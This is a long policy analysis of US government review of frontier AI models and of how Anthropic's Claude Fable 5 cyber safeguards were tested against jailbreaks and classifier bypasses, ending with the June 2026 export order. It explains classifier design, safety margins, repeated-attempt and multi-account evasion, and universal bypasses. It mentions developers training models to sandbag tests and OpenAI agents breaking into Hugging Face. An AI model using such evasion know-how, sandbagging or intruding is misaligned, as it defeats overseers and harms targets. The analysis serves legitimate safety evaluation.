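A White House official announced on 3 August that the framework had been completed by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmark, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the threshold is also classified. The order does not classify the framework, but the official defended keeping it private, saying the government need not share something with everyone just because it is unclassified. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House had still not published it in September. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system.

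Most of what is known comes from unnamed people familiar with the meetings. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present national security risks. One person familiar with the briefing said that neither state-of-the-art abilities nor national security risks had a clear definition. Officials from several agencies carry out the review in secure facilities that log access in detail. Open-weight models appear to be left out. If so, the process doesn't cover the models that are hardest to control, because nobody can withdraw the weights once people have downloaded them.

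The government reportedly told companies to submit models that were nearly ready for launch. This lets reviewers test something very close to the finished product, but it doesn't address danger during development. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were running partly on an unreleased model. OpenAI's own Critical level does apply during development.

The government was already reviewing models before the framework existed. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that officials delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and then approved it. It is less certain whether the government asked OpenAI to limit the first release to vetted partners. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) says only that officials worked closely with the company before the model's debut on 9 July. Despite the order's disclaimer, a developer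 that waits for officials to approve a release is in much the same position as one that needs a licence. It also has fewer protections, because a licensing law would normally set out the criteria and a way to appeal.

### What secrecy protects

There are good reasons to keep the test tasks secret. A realistic cyber test may contain working exploits or unpatched flaws that an attacker could use. Published tasks also end up in training data, which is why OpenAI built its replacement for ExploitBench in private.

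A developer with a copy of the tasks could also deliberately train its model to fail them while leaving its general hacking ability intact. Developers may want a low score here, unlike on most benchmarks, because designation can cause delays. The sandbagging contest that Taylor and colleagues described suggests that auditors would struggle to notice such training.

These arguments are weaker for the threshold itself. Publishing an exact passing score would help a developer stay just below it, but a definition in words would reveal much less. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have published definitions without publishing every task behind them. A foreign intelligence service gains little from learning that the United States worries about models that write zero-day exploits unaided. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) suggests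 that the secrecy around the benchmark may be partly unavoidable, but some of it seems avoidable.

The case for keeping the framework secret is weaker still. How long a review lasts, who may see the model and how officials protect a company's trade secrets are ordinary administrative rules. Keeping them private mainly hurts companies that were not invited to the meetings. These companies may not know whether they are allowed to ask if their models are likely to be covered, while companies inside the process can ask and plan their launches around the answer. According to Nolan, smaller developers and those that publish their weights fear that customers will come to prefer "government-approved" closed models.

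Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was also unclear whether any allied governments could count as trusted partners, and Conner asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments at all. The answer directly affects the British government, because AISI's tests depend on early access to American models. Meanwhile, the NSA's ambitions have grown, with a top official saying in August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models. Its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

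The most serious drawback is that outsiders cannot check whether the NSA treats similar models alike. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, expects the process to be arbitrary and burdensome. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, argues that a rulebook cannot protect the public if only technology companies have read it. The NSA could meet both objections without publishing any test tasks by announcing which models it has designated, giving brief reasons and letting independent experts with security clearances audit its decisions.

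Three agencies, including the NSA, have since published a verdict of this kind. On 2 December 2026 they announced that weaknesses AI companies had found in some of the cryptography now in use posed no immediate and widespread threat. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, they did not name the systems affected. This avoided giving attackers a guide, but it meant the public had to take the conclusion on trust.

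### CAISI becomes CAISSI

Until June 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian body in the US Commerce Department, published some of the results of its model tests. It had relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic dating back to the Biden administration. In the week after Trump signed the executive order, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while they put the order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued to test models internally.

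In the autumn the administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. By 8 November, CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

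The centre had no permanent leader by then. The White House had removed one director in April within days of his appointment, and his successor resigned after a few months. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. The Associated Press reported that it had stopped publishing research, but it helped write guidance on incidents involving AI agents that came out on 16 October. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes that guidance.

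Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the president might bring it more attention and money. Events in June give some support to the second view. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government forced it offline, but its work had little influence on the decision. Its independence had not given it much power. Moving it closer to the White House may give it more, but the people who use its evidence would then also control what it could publish and could easily suppress inconvenient results.

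### The American AI Security Act

On 10 November 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make government review compulsory. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before first release, and again before releasing a substantially modified version. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, they would also have to supply information about training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would check whether a model poses serious cyber threats or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, extendable once by another 30, and a developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before releasing the model.

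Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. Others in Congress want a different agency in charge. Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the rival FRONTIER Act, told Fortune that AI oversight belongs in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". A compulsory NSA review would cover developers who would otherwise decline to take part, but it wouldn't by itself make the threshold easier to check.

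The bill is unlikely to pass in its present form, because it lapses when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. A new version would face a friendlier Congress, since Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Neither majority reaches the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and Trump rejected even a voluntary 90-day review.

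If the government misses its deadline, the bill allows the developer to release the model. This protects companies from an agency that never answers, but it also means the law would treat a model as safe enough to release when the NSA has not finished testing it. OpenAI did the reverse with Astra in August. Whether 60 days is long enough would depend on the NSA's staff and computing budget, since a thorough test of one model can require hundreds of long runs.

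## Testing safeguards: narrow and universal bypasses

A developer can sell a model with dangerous hacking skills if its safeguards keep those skills away from ordinary users, as Anthropic tried to do with Claude Fable 5. Anthropic expected people to find ways past the safeguards, but thought most of these bypasses would unlock little of importance and the serious ones would be slow and expensive to find. Whether this was reasonable depends on what a bypass unlocks and how hard skilled people had looked for the most serious ones.

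Anthropic added the safeguards because the model underlying Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had done so well on hacking tests, although the company's own rules did not require them. Its Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold, but its Frontier Compliance Framework divides cyber risk into two tiers. Models in the lower tier still need human help to complete large operations, while those in the upper tier can run them alone and develop new methods of attack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 puts their underlying model in the lower tier.

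### Refusals, classifiers, access limits and monitoring

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can often talk a model out of refusing. Soon after Fable 5's release, a researcher claimed to have done so. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that nearly all language models have long had this weakness. It said the researcher's result was not a true bypass, because the classifiers run separately and were still working. The distinction is sound, because a user who persuades the model to cooperate still has to get the answer past the classifiers. But it also lets Anthropic discount embarrassing reports of this kind, so it matters how well the classifiers work.

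Fable 5's cyber classifier has two stages. A probe, which reads the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, screens all traffic. If the probe flags a conversation, a separate language model examines it, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block. Anthropic modelled this system on the design described in its paper *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. In that design, running the second stage on only a few conversations cut the added computation to about 1%, from 23.7% for an earlier version. In a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5, that system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. But it covered weapons topics, which few people ask about, whereas Fable 5's classifiers must also handle programming, which many customers do all day.

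Access limits let a developer offer more to people it has checked. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to vetted partners, and it directs other security professionals to Claude Opus 4.8 through a verification programme. An attacker could still pose as a legitimate customer or steal a real customer's login key.

Monitoring is meant to catch attacks that the other measures missed. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, including business customers' data, to investigate new bypasses and attacks spread over many requests. It can then close accounts and retrain its classifiers. However, closing an account doesn't take away a working exploit that the user has already obtained.

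### Fable 5's four categories

After the release, Anthropic published a scheme that sorts cyber requests into four categories:

| Category | Reason for the category | Examples | Intended treatment at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prohibited** | Helps attackers far more than defenders, is openly criminal, or could do very great harm | Ransomware and other malware, stealing data, sabotaging power or water systems | Block everything |
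| **High-risk dual use** | Part of security professionals' daily work, but it imitates a real attack | Authorised test break-ins, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better identify trustworthy users |
| **Low-risk dual use** | Tends to help defence more | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find, testing encryption protocols | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
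| **Benign** | Little or no chance of abuse | Debugging, repairing known flaws, installing patches, analysing malware, teaching | Allow; any block is a mistake |

The prohibited category includes some legitimate work. Defenders regularly practise evading antivirus software, for example, but Anthropic blocks help with this because real attackers do it so often. The scheme does not cover some other misconduct, such as cheating in video games or getting the model to reveal its standing instructions, which Anthropic publishes. A headline about a "jailbreak" of Fable 5 may therefore have nothing to do with hacking.

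Vulnerability finding appears in two categories, depending on what other models can do, so a high-risk search may become low-risk when a rival releases a better model. The rule is also hard to apply in advance, because when a user asks Fable 5 to look for flaws in a program, nobody yet knows whether the program contains an obvious mistake or one that only a handful of experts could spot. A classifier can examine the answer as well as the request, but it still has to estimate how difficult the flaw was to find.

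### The safety margin

Anthropic deals with some of this uncertainty through a safety margin, a band of requests that it blocks even though they are probably harmless. The margin includes much of the low-risk category and some benign requests. Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin also means that a bypass lets through fewer harmful requests. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100 for apparent danger, and the truly harmful ones start at 70. The developer blocks everything from 40 upwards, which leaves a margin of 30 points. Someone then finds a wording that lowers any request's score by 20 points. A harmful request that would have scored 75 now scores 55 and is still blocked. A probably harmless one that would have scored 50 now scores 30 and gets through. Without the margin, the same wording would have let through harmful requests that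 normally score below 90. Real classifiers don't work on a scale this simple, and a technique may disguise one kind of request much better than another, but this is the basic reason for blocking more than the developer wants to block.

The safety margin also inconveniences honest users. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" moved a user to the weaker model the day after launch. The biology classifier triggered the switch. Anthropic soon corrected the classifier for this question and later narrowed it so that it would block far fewer harmless requests.

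Anthropic also changed its cyber rules. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, reports that every user can search source code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic still kept a wide safety margin because the new model was better at hacking, but it reported fewer mistaken blocks than Fable 5 had at launch. A technique that only got Fable 5 to look for flaws in source code could therefore have counted as a bypass in June and ordinary use in September. This supports Anthropic's view that some bypasses matter very little. It also means that Anthropic can change how many bypasses people find by changing which uses it allows.

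### How many alarms are false

Even an accurate classifier will mostly flag harmless sessions, because harmful ones are so rare. Suppose a service handles a million sessions and 100 of them are harmful. Its classifier flags 99% of the harmful sessions and 4% of the harmless ones. These rates are invented, but they give:

- 0.99 × 100 = 99 harmful sessions flagged
- 0.04 × 999,900 = 39,996 harmless sessions flagged

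The total is 40,095, of which about one in 405 is harmful. More generally, if *h* is the share of sessions that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of flagged sessions that are harmful is

*dh* / (*dh* + *f*(1 − *h*))

When *h* is tiny, *f* affects this share far more than the detection rate does. Raising detection from 99% to 100% would flag one more harmful session, while halving the false-alarm rate would remove nearly 20,000 harmless ones. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct alarms and also covers biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival.

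With so many false alarms, a developer can't reasonably close every flagged account. Spending five minutes on each of the 40,095 sessions would take staff more than 3,300 hours. Sending flagged requests to a weaker model is milder because the people affected, most of whom have done nothing wrong, still get an answer.

A second check helps a good deal. If it confirmed 99% of the harmful sessions and wrongly confirmed 2% of the harmless ones, about 98 harmful and 800 harmless sessions would remain, few enough for people to review. About one in nine would be harmful. This calculation holds only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes. The second check would not stop a disguised request that fools both.

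### What makes a bypass narrow

Whether a bypass is narrow or universal depends only on how much it unlocks. It doesn't matter how strange the prompt looks, how long it took to write or how many people know about it. For example, a simple sentence that has spread all over the internet can still be narrow if it unlocks little.

Anthropic describes three kinds of bypass. A minor bypass reaches only the safety margin or, sometimes, ambiguous behaviour beyond it. For instance, it might get Fable 5 to scan a public website when the classifier would normally block the scan. A narrow harmful bypass unlocks one behaviour that the safeguards need to block, such as writing a particular type of exploit. A universal bypass unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviours with the same technique, so a user could find a flaw, exploit it and then hide the intrusion.

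It is not always clear whether a bypass is "minor". Anthropic's explanation of the margin gives vulnerability finding as an example of ambiguous behaviour, and a bypass that reaches ambiguous behaviour can still be minor. But the four-category scheme classes finding flaws that other models miss as high-risk. A bypass that unlocked such searches could therefore be minor under Anthropic's explanation and seriously harmful under the scheme. The scheme's classification is better because it depends on what the attacker gains.

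"Universal" also has more than one meaning. The launch announcement defines a universal bypass as one that lets a user interact with the model as if it had no safeguards. Anthropic's later post requires only that the technique unlock a whole class of harmful behaviours. A bypass that worked on most offensive tasks but failed on a few might meet only the later definition. When a developer reports that nobody has found a universal bypass, readers need to know which definition it used and what the testers tried.

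### Breadth and severity

How many tasks a bypass unlocks is a separate question from how harmful those tasks are. A very broad bypass might get a model to do 200 tasks in the safety margin, yet give an attacker almost nothing because free software can do them all. A bypass that only gets the model to find severe, previously unknown flaws in a widely used operating system is narrow, but a criminal group could use it to do enormous damage.

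Anthropic typically rates narrow harmful bypasses as low to moderate in severity, reasoning that narrowness limits the attacker. It often does, but much less when the technique helps with the one stage where attackers usually get stuck. Anthropic's draft scale for grading bypasses accounts for this by scoring breadth separately from the capability gained and letting assessors raise the overall rating if a narrow technique produces a critical new flaw in widely used software.

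A technique can be broad in different ways. It might help an attacker find only one kind of flaw but in any program, or help with every stage of an attack but on only one program. An attacker who wants many victims would prefer the first, while a spy who wants to break into one ministry might need the second.

Some techniques that get past the safeguards also make the model's answers worse. In Anthropic's tests of weapons classifiers, certain bypasses cut a model's score on a set of advanced science questions from 74% to as low as 32%. Others lowered it less, so a tester cannot assume that a model is harmless after a bypass. The tester has to compare its answers with those it gives when the safeguards are off.

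### Repeated attempts

Repeated attempts raise the chance of getting past a safeguard, just as they raise the chance of success in capability tests. To use invented numbers again, if a classifier blocks 99% of harmful requests and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

A developer can reduce this risk by counting blocked requests. If it suspends an account after five blocks, the chance that a request gets through before the suspension is about 5% (1 − 0.99^5). An attacker with 20 accounts gets 100 attempts before losing them all, which brings the chance back to 63%. The developer therefore has to notice that the accounts belong to the same person.

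Relying on a simple count of blocks would also penalize honest customers. With a 4% false-alarm rate, someone who used the model for 100 harmless sessions would have about a 37% chance of being blocked at least five times. Security engineers would be blocked more often, because their ordinary work is more likely to look like an attack. Monitoring has to take into account what the blocked requests have in common, such as repeated rewordings of the same demand for an exploit.

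An attacker may also fail 300 times, then find a wording that works nearly every time. After that, the developer can't use the 99% figure to estimate that attacker's chance of success. This possibility is the main reason testers search for universal bypasses as well as measuring how often ordinary attacks fail.

### How testers attack the safeguards

The easiest test sends plainly harmful requests without disguise and counts how many the classifiers flag. Anthropic ran Fable 5's safeguards on ExploitBench, the test of exploit-writing on which Astra later got a perfect score. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs. That is good coverage, but all the runs came from 41 flaws in one piece of software, and nobody was trying to deceive the classifiers. On average, the flag came after 27 exchanges between the model and its tools, so the model had already done some work. The exact percentage matters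 less than whether that early work would be useful to an attacker.

Red-teaming tests how well safeguards hold up when people deliberately try to defeat them with disguised requests. One outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defences. The model complied with none of them, with or without any of 30 publicly known bypass techniques. This rules out the simplest kind of attack, but it is less informative about unpublished techniques or long sessions in which the attacker builds up gradually to the harmful request.

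Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports a less flattering result from 0DIN, a security vendor, which found that 11 previously known bypasses worked on Fable 5 on the first day. 0DIN considers this a minimum because the model's withdrawal cut the testing short. By the same count, 91 had worked on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The count alone doesn't show how many of the 11 got past the cyber classifiers or unlocked anything dangerous, and 0DIN has an interest in finding problems. Still, the result indicates that some published techniques continued to work, and it supports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 was much harder to bypass than its predecessors.

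Bug bounties pay outsiders to report bypasses. An external bounty on Fable 5's classifiers produced no universal bypass in more than 1,000 hours of testing. Anthropic opened another bounty after restoring access to the model. How much effort a bounty attracts depends partly on how much it pays. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes an earlier bounty for biological and chemical weapons safeguards that paid up to $26,000. If a good universal bypass took a skilled person 50 hours, the maximum payment would work out to $520 an hour. Anthropic acknowledged that the bounty would work less well if bypasses became worth more elsewhere. That seems a bigger problem for bounties on cyber safeguards, given how much zero-days sell for.

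The UK AI Security Institute has often had more success than the bounties. According to a report covered by Computer Weekly, it had found some way past every system it tested, though the time its experts needed to find a universal bypass had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. They needed six hours to find one for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, according to The Decoder. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied for the test, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking whether the final version was better. The test therefore doesn't establish whether the version on sale had a universal bypass.

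The institute had only a brief initial period to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. It did not find a universal bypass, but Anthropic disclosed that the institute had "made progress towards one".

Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed the same safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", which is the only public account of CAISI's view. CAISI was no longer publishing its assessments, so outsiders can't see what it tested or any reservations it had.

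### What "no universal bypass found" supports

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic reported that the government, the British institute, private firms and its own staff had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal bypass. At the end of the month, it repeated that none was known. This is evidence that universal bypasses were hard to find, but Anthropic never claimed they were impossible.

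A simple calculation gives an idea of how hard this is. Suppose testers find universal bypasses at a constant average rate of *r* per hour. The chance of finding none in *t* hours is then *e*^(−*rt*). Finding none in 1,000 hours would rule out, at 95% confidence, any rate above about one per 334 hours. But if the true rate were one per 1,000 hours, testers would still have a 37% chance of finding none. After release, the product might be available to hundreds of millions of people. If just 10,000 of them each spent an hour looking, they would find about ten universal bypasses at that rate.

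The calculation is also too generous because it treats every tester's hour as equal. In Anthropic's public challenge on earlier chemical weapons classifiers, 339 people got past the safeguards on the first of eight questions, but only four managed all eight. Those four took at least 33 hours each and 50 on average. A thousand hours of testing by people like the other 335 would be little evidence of what those four could do. A few hours from a strong team may be better evidence than months of amateur effort, which makes the British institute's early progress on Fable 5 more worrying than it looks from the raw totals.

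Anthropic replies that slow and expensive bypasses give it time to respond. Some evidence supports this. In a 2025 test, the company trained a classifier on variations of attacks it had already seen, and the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took less than an hour, though checking and releasing one could take days. False alarms on one set of biology questions also rose, from 17.9% to 21.5%. In June 2026 Anthropic similarly retrained Fable 5's classifier to block one reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure does not measure how well the safeguards resist new techniques.

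A fast repair helps only if the developer learns of the bypass before it has done much harm, and hacking may leave less time for this than biological weapons do. Anthropic designed its 2025 safeguards on the assumption that a would-be weapons maker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Getting that many answers takes a broad bypass that keeps working. Anthropic acknowledged that its protection was weaker against threats that need only a little help. In hacking, a single answer containing a severe zero-day could be enough, and a narrow bypass might provide it. The lack of a known universal bypass is therefore less reassuring for a hacking model than for one that might assist with biological weapons.

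A person who reports a bypass usually demonstrates it on one or two tasks, so it may unlock more than the report shows. To establish that the bypass is narrow, testers have to try it on tasks from every blocked category, enough times to notice if it works only occasionally. They also have to try reasonable variations, since an attacker would. Anthropic classed the bypasses reported by the end of June 2026 as minor, including the one from Amazon researchers that had led the government to act.

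## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Three days after Claude Fable 5 went on sale, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to it and to Mythos 5. Officials had just learned that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass the safeguards. Anthropic and the government agree on most of the dates but disagree about how serious the bypass was, what officials asked for before the order, and whether Anthropic refused. Much of the evidence on these disputed points comes from anonymous sources.

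### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Amazon was one of the first Glasswing members, sold access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, and had invested at least $13 billion in the company. That week, Amazon researchers tested Fable 5 and got information from it that the safeguards should have blocked.

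*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the finding reached the government, mostly from unnamed sources. Amazon told Anthropic first. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials on a scheduled call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Anthropic's hacking models because of the danger to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day and added that the hacking abilities of other companies' models also worried him.

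Other accounts make this look less accidental. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) relays a Politico report in which an unnamed source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Amazon said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss the details. If officials did ask Amazon to look at Fable 5, they were probably uneasy about the model before they heard of any bypass.

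An Anthropic source told Axios that the government telephoned at 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat". A letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before letting anyone abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, use either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, because US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

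Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

Lutnick justified the order by citing the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Gizmodo reports that he did not mention cybersecurity or the conversation with Jassy. Anthropic said that night that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a bypass. Lutnick relied on export-control powers that the Commerce Department had never used before, according to an expert consulted by Reuters.

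### What the Amazon researchers found

Anthropic's second description of the finding was less flattering than its first. On 12 June, Anthropic wrote that it had seen the technique identify "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". On 30 June, after two weeks of reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, it added that in one case the model had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. This matters because Anthropic had meant Fable 5's safeguards to block exploit-writing. When Anthropic published the first description, it had already read the report it believed was behind the order. It may have thought the demonstration too trivial to mention, or it may have learned of it later.

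The only detailed outside description of the report comes from Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security. Anthropic gave her the report privately and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that she appears to be the only outside expert to have read it. By her account, the researchers tried Fable 5, Mythos and an Opus model, using open-source code with publicly recorded vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted flaws. They got fixes for the flaws and took several manual steps to produce scripts that tested whether the fixes worked. Moussouris considers all of this ordinary defensive work.

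Moussouris's test scripts and Anthropic's "demonstration" may be the same thing. Engineers often check a repair by running code that tries to trigger the original flaw, and an attacker could use the same code to learn how to trigger it on an unrepaired machine. This is only a guess, since neither Moussouris nor Anthropic makes the connection, but it would explain why officials saw an exploit in what she considered a routine test.

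If Moussouris is right about the test code, the experiment could not have shown Fable 5 finding a zero-day in software people use. The recorded flaws were already public, and the planted ones existed only in code written for the test. The planted flaws are better evidence of skill because the model can't have read about them in training. But an attacker who copied the researchers' results would have gained little or nothing to use against a real target.

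Moussouris is well qualified but not neutral. She helped negotiate exemptions for defensive work from an earlier set of international export controls, so she already knew how such rules can harm defenders and had argued against rules that did. She also sits on a technical committee that advises the Commerce Department, which issued the order. Willison (2026) quotes an article in The Atlantic in which she said that Anthropic was not paying her. But Anthropic did choose her, and nobody else outside the dispute has published a reading of the report.

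The report appears not to be public, and press accounts of its contents rely on Moussouris, Anthropic or unnamed people. None of these accounts mentions an independent group repeating Amazon's experiment. Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog.

### Anthropic's comparison with other models

Anthropic ran its own tests and reports that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. It also says that all eight models it tested on the exploit demonstration could reproduce it. These were the same three models, GPT-5.4 and four older or smaller Claude models, including Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's smallest and cheapest line.

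If these results are correct, what Amazon demonstrated provided almost no uplift, because anyone could have got the same output from a model already on sale. Anthropic also said in its first statement that other public models found the flaws without a bypass.

The comparison doesn't show how much more the technique could have unlocked. The task is easy enough for Haiku 4.5, so Fable 5 could complete it whether the bypass released a little of its ability or nearly all of it. Anthropic says the technique exposed no hacking ability unique to its strongest models, but it has not published the tests behind that conclusion, the number of attempts each model needed, or how much help each model received. An outsider with Amazon's test code could check much of the comparison fairly cheaply, because the other models are publicly available.

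### The competing accounts

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, gave the government's side in a post on X that weekend. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports his claim that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed the bypass as not serious and refused to fix it. According to Nolan, Sacks said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and issued the order reluctantly after he refused. Other officials complained anonymously in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), which also includes Anthropic's replies.

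| Disputed point | The administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| **Whether the government had accepted the release** | An unnamed official told Axios that Anthropic knew a bypass was possible and released the model anyway | Anthropic says it had explicit approval; an unnamed person close to the company told Reuters the same |
| **Whether officials tried something milder first** | An unnamed official told Axios that they spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model | An unnamed source told Nolan that nobody had warned the company of a security threat before the 90-minute deadline |
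| **Whether Anthropic refused to act** | Sacks, on the record, says Amodei refused | An unnamed source told Axios that the company did not refuse to resolve the issue |
| **Whether Chinese access was a reason** | One unnamed person told Albergotti that it was part of the reason | A spokesperson says the White House did not raise it in talks about the bypass |
| **Whether the Pentagon dispute was a reason** | Sacks, on the record, says it was not | Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and did not allege retaliation |

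On 13 June a source close to Anthropic said only that the company had notified the government several times and that the government "did not object", but by 15 June the company was claiming explicit approval. No law required approval at the time, so it is unclear who could have given it or in what form. Anthropic could have taken an encouraging remark from one agency as permission, even if the Treasury gave that remark no weight.

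Officials' complaint that Anthropic failed to "honor" the executive order on AI has a similar problem, because Trump had signed it only a week before Fable 5's release and agencies had not finished designing the order's voluntary review process. Officials may have expected Anthropic to act as though the process already existed.

The two accounts of Friday are easier to reconcile. Officials could have spent the morning urging Anthropic to withdraw the model without describing the bypass as a national security threat. The 90 minutes would have run out at 2:30 p.m., and the letter came almost three hours later, leaving time for more calls. In these conversations Anthropic argued that the bypass was simple and narrow and that other models could produce the same results. Nolan relays Politico's report that Bessent told Amodei during one call that he was making a bad decision, which sounds like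 a reply to someone who had just refused a request.

The request itself is less clear. Sacks described a choice between a fix and a withdrawal. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites Politico as reporting that the company was asked to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. Anthropic could take a product offline in an afternoon, but it could hardly train, check and release a new classifier that quickly. With a 90-minute deadline, a demand for a fix or a withdrawal was in practice a demand for a withdrawal. Amodei may therefore have rejected the only option available that day while remaining willing to repair the safeguards. If so, Sacks and the Anthropic source could both be describing the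 same conversation fairly.

The reports about China contain two different allegations. Albergotti reports a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos by unclear means. Nolan, summarizing Albergotti's reporting, describes a suspicion that the group had already used the bypass that Amazon found. That would be far more serious, because a hostile group would have been exploiting the weakness before Anthropic could repair it. Nolan adds that the evidence for this was unclear, and no named official has made the claim in these reports.

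An earlier dispute over Mythos is better documented, although accounts of it also rely heavily on unnamed sources. Herrera and Nolan, drawing partly on The Washington Post, report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, that Anthropic wanted to give access to Mythos. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Press reports named SK Telecom, which denied any such links. The White House told Axios that it first threatened Anthropic with export controls over this case, a couple of weeks before the order. A source close to Anthropic said the company cut off the customer without any such threat. According to the Post, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

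This quarrel fits the letter's wording better than Amazon's finding does. Lutnick wrote about foreign military intelligence, and he restricted Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5. Mythos 5's users were vetted partners who already had fewer safeguards to get past, so a bypass of Fable 5's classifiers gave nobody new access to Mythos 5. Officials may have covered both products because they share a model. But Amazon's report probably prompted an action that some officials already wanted.

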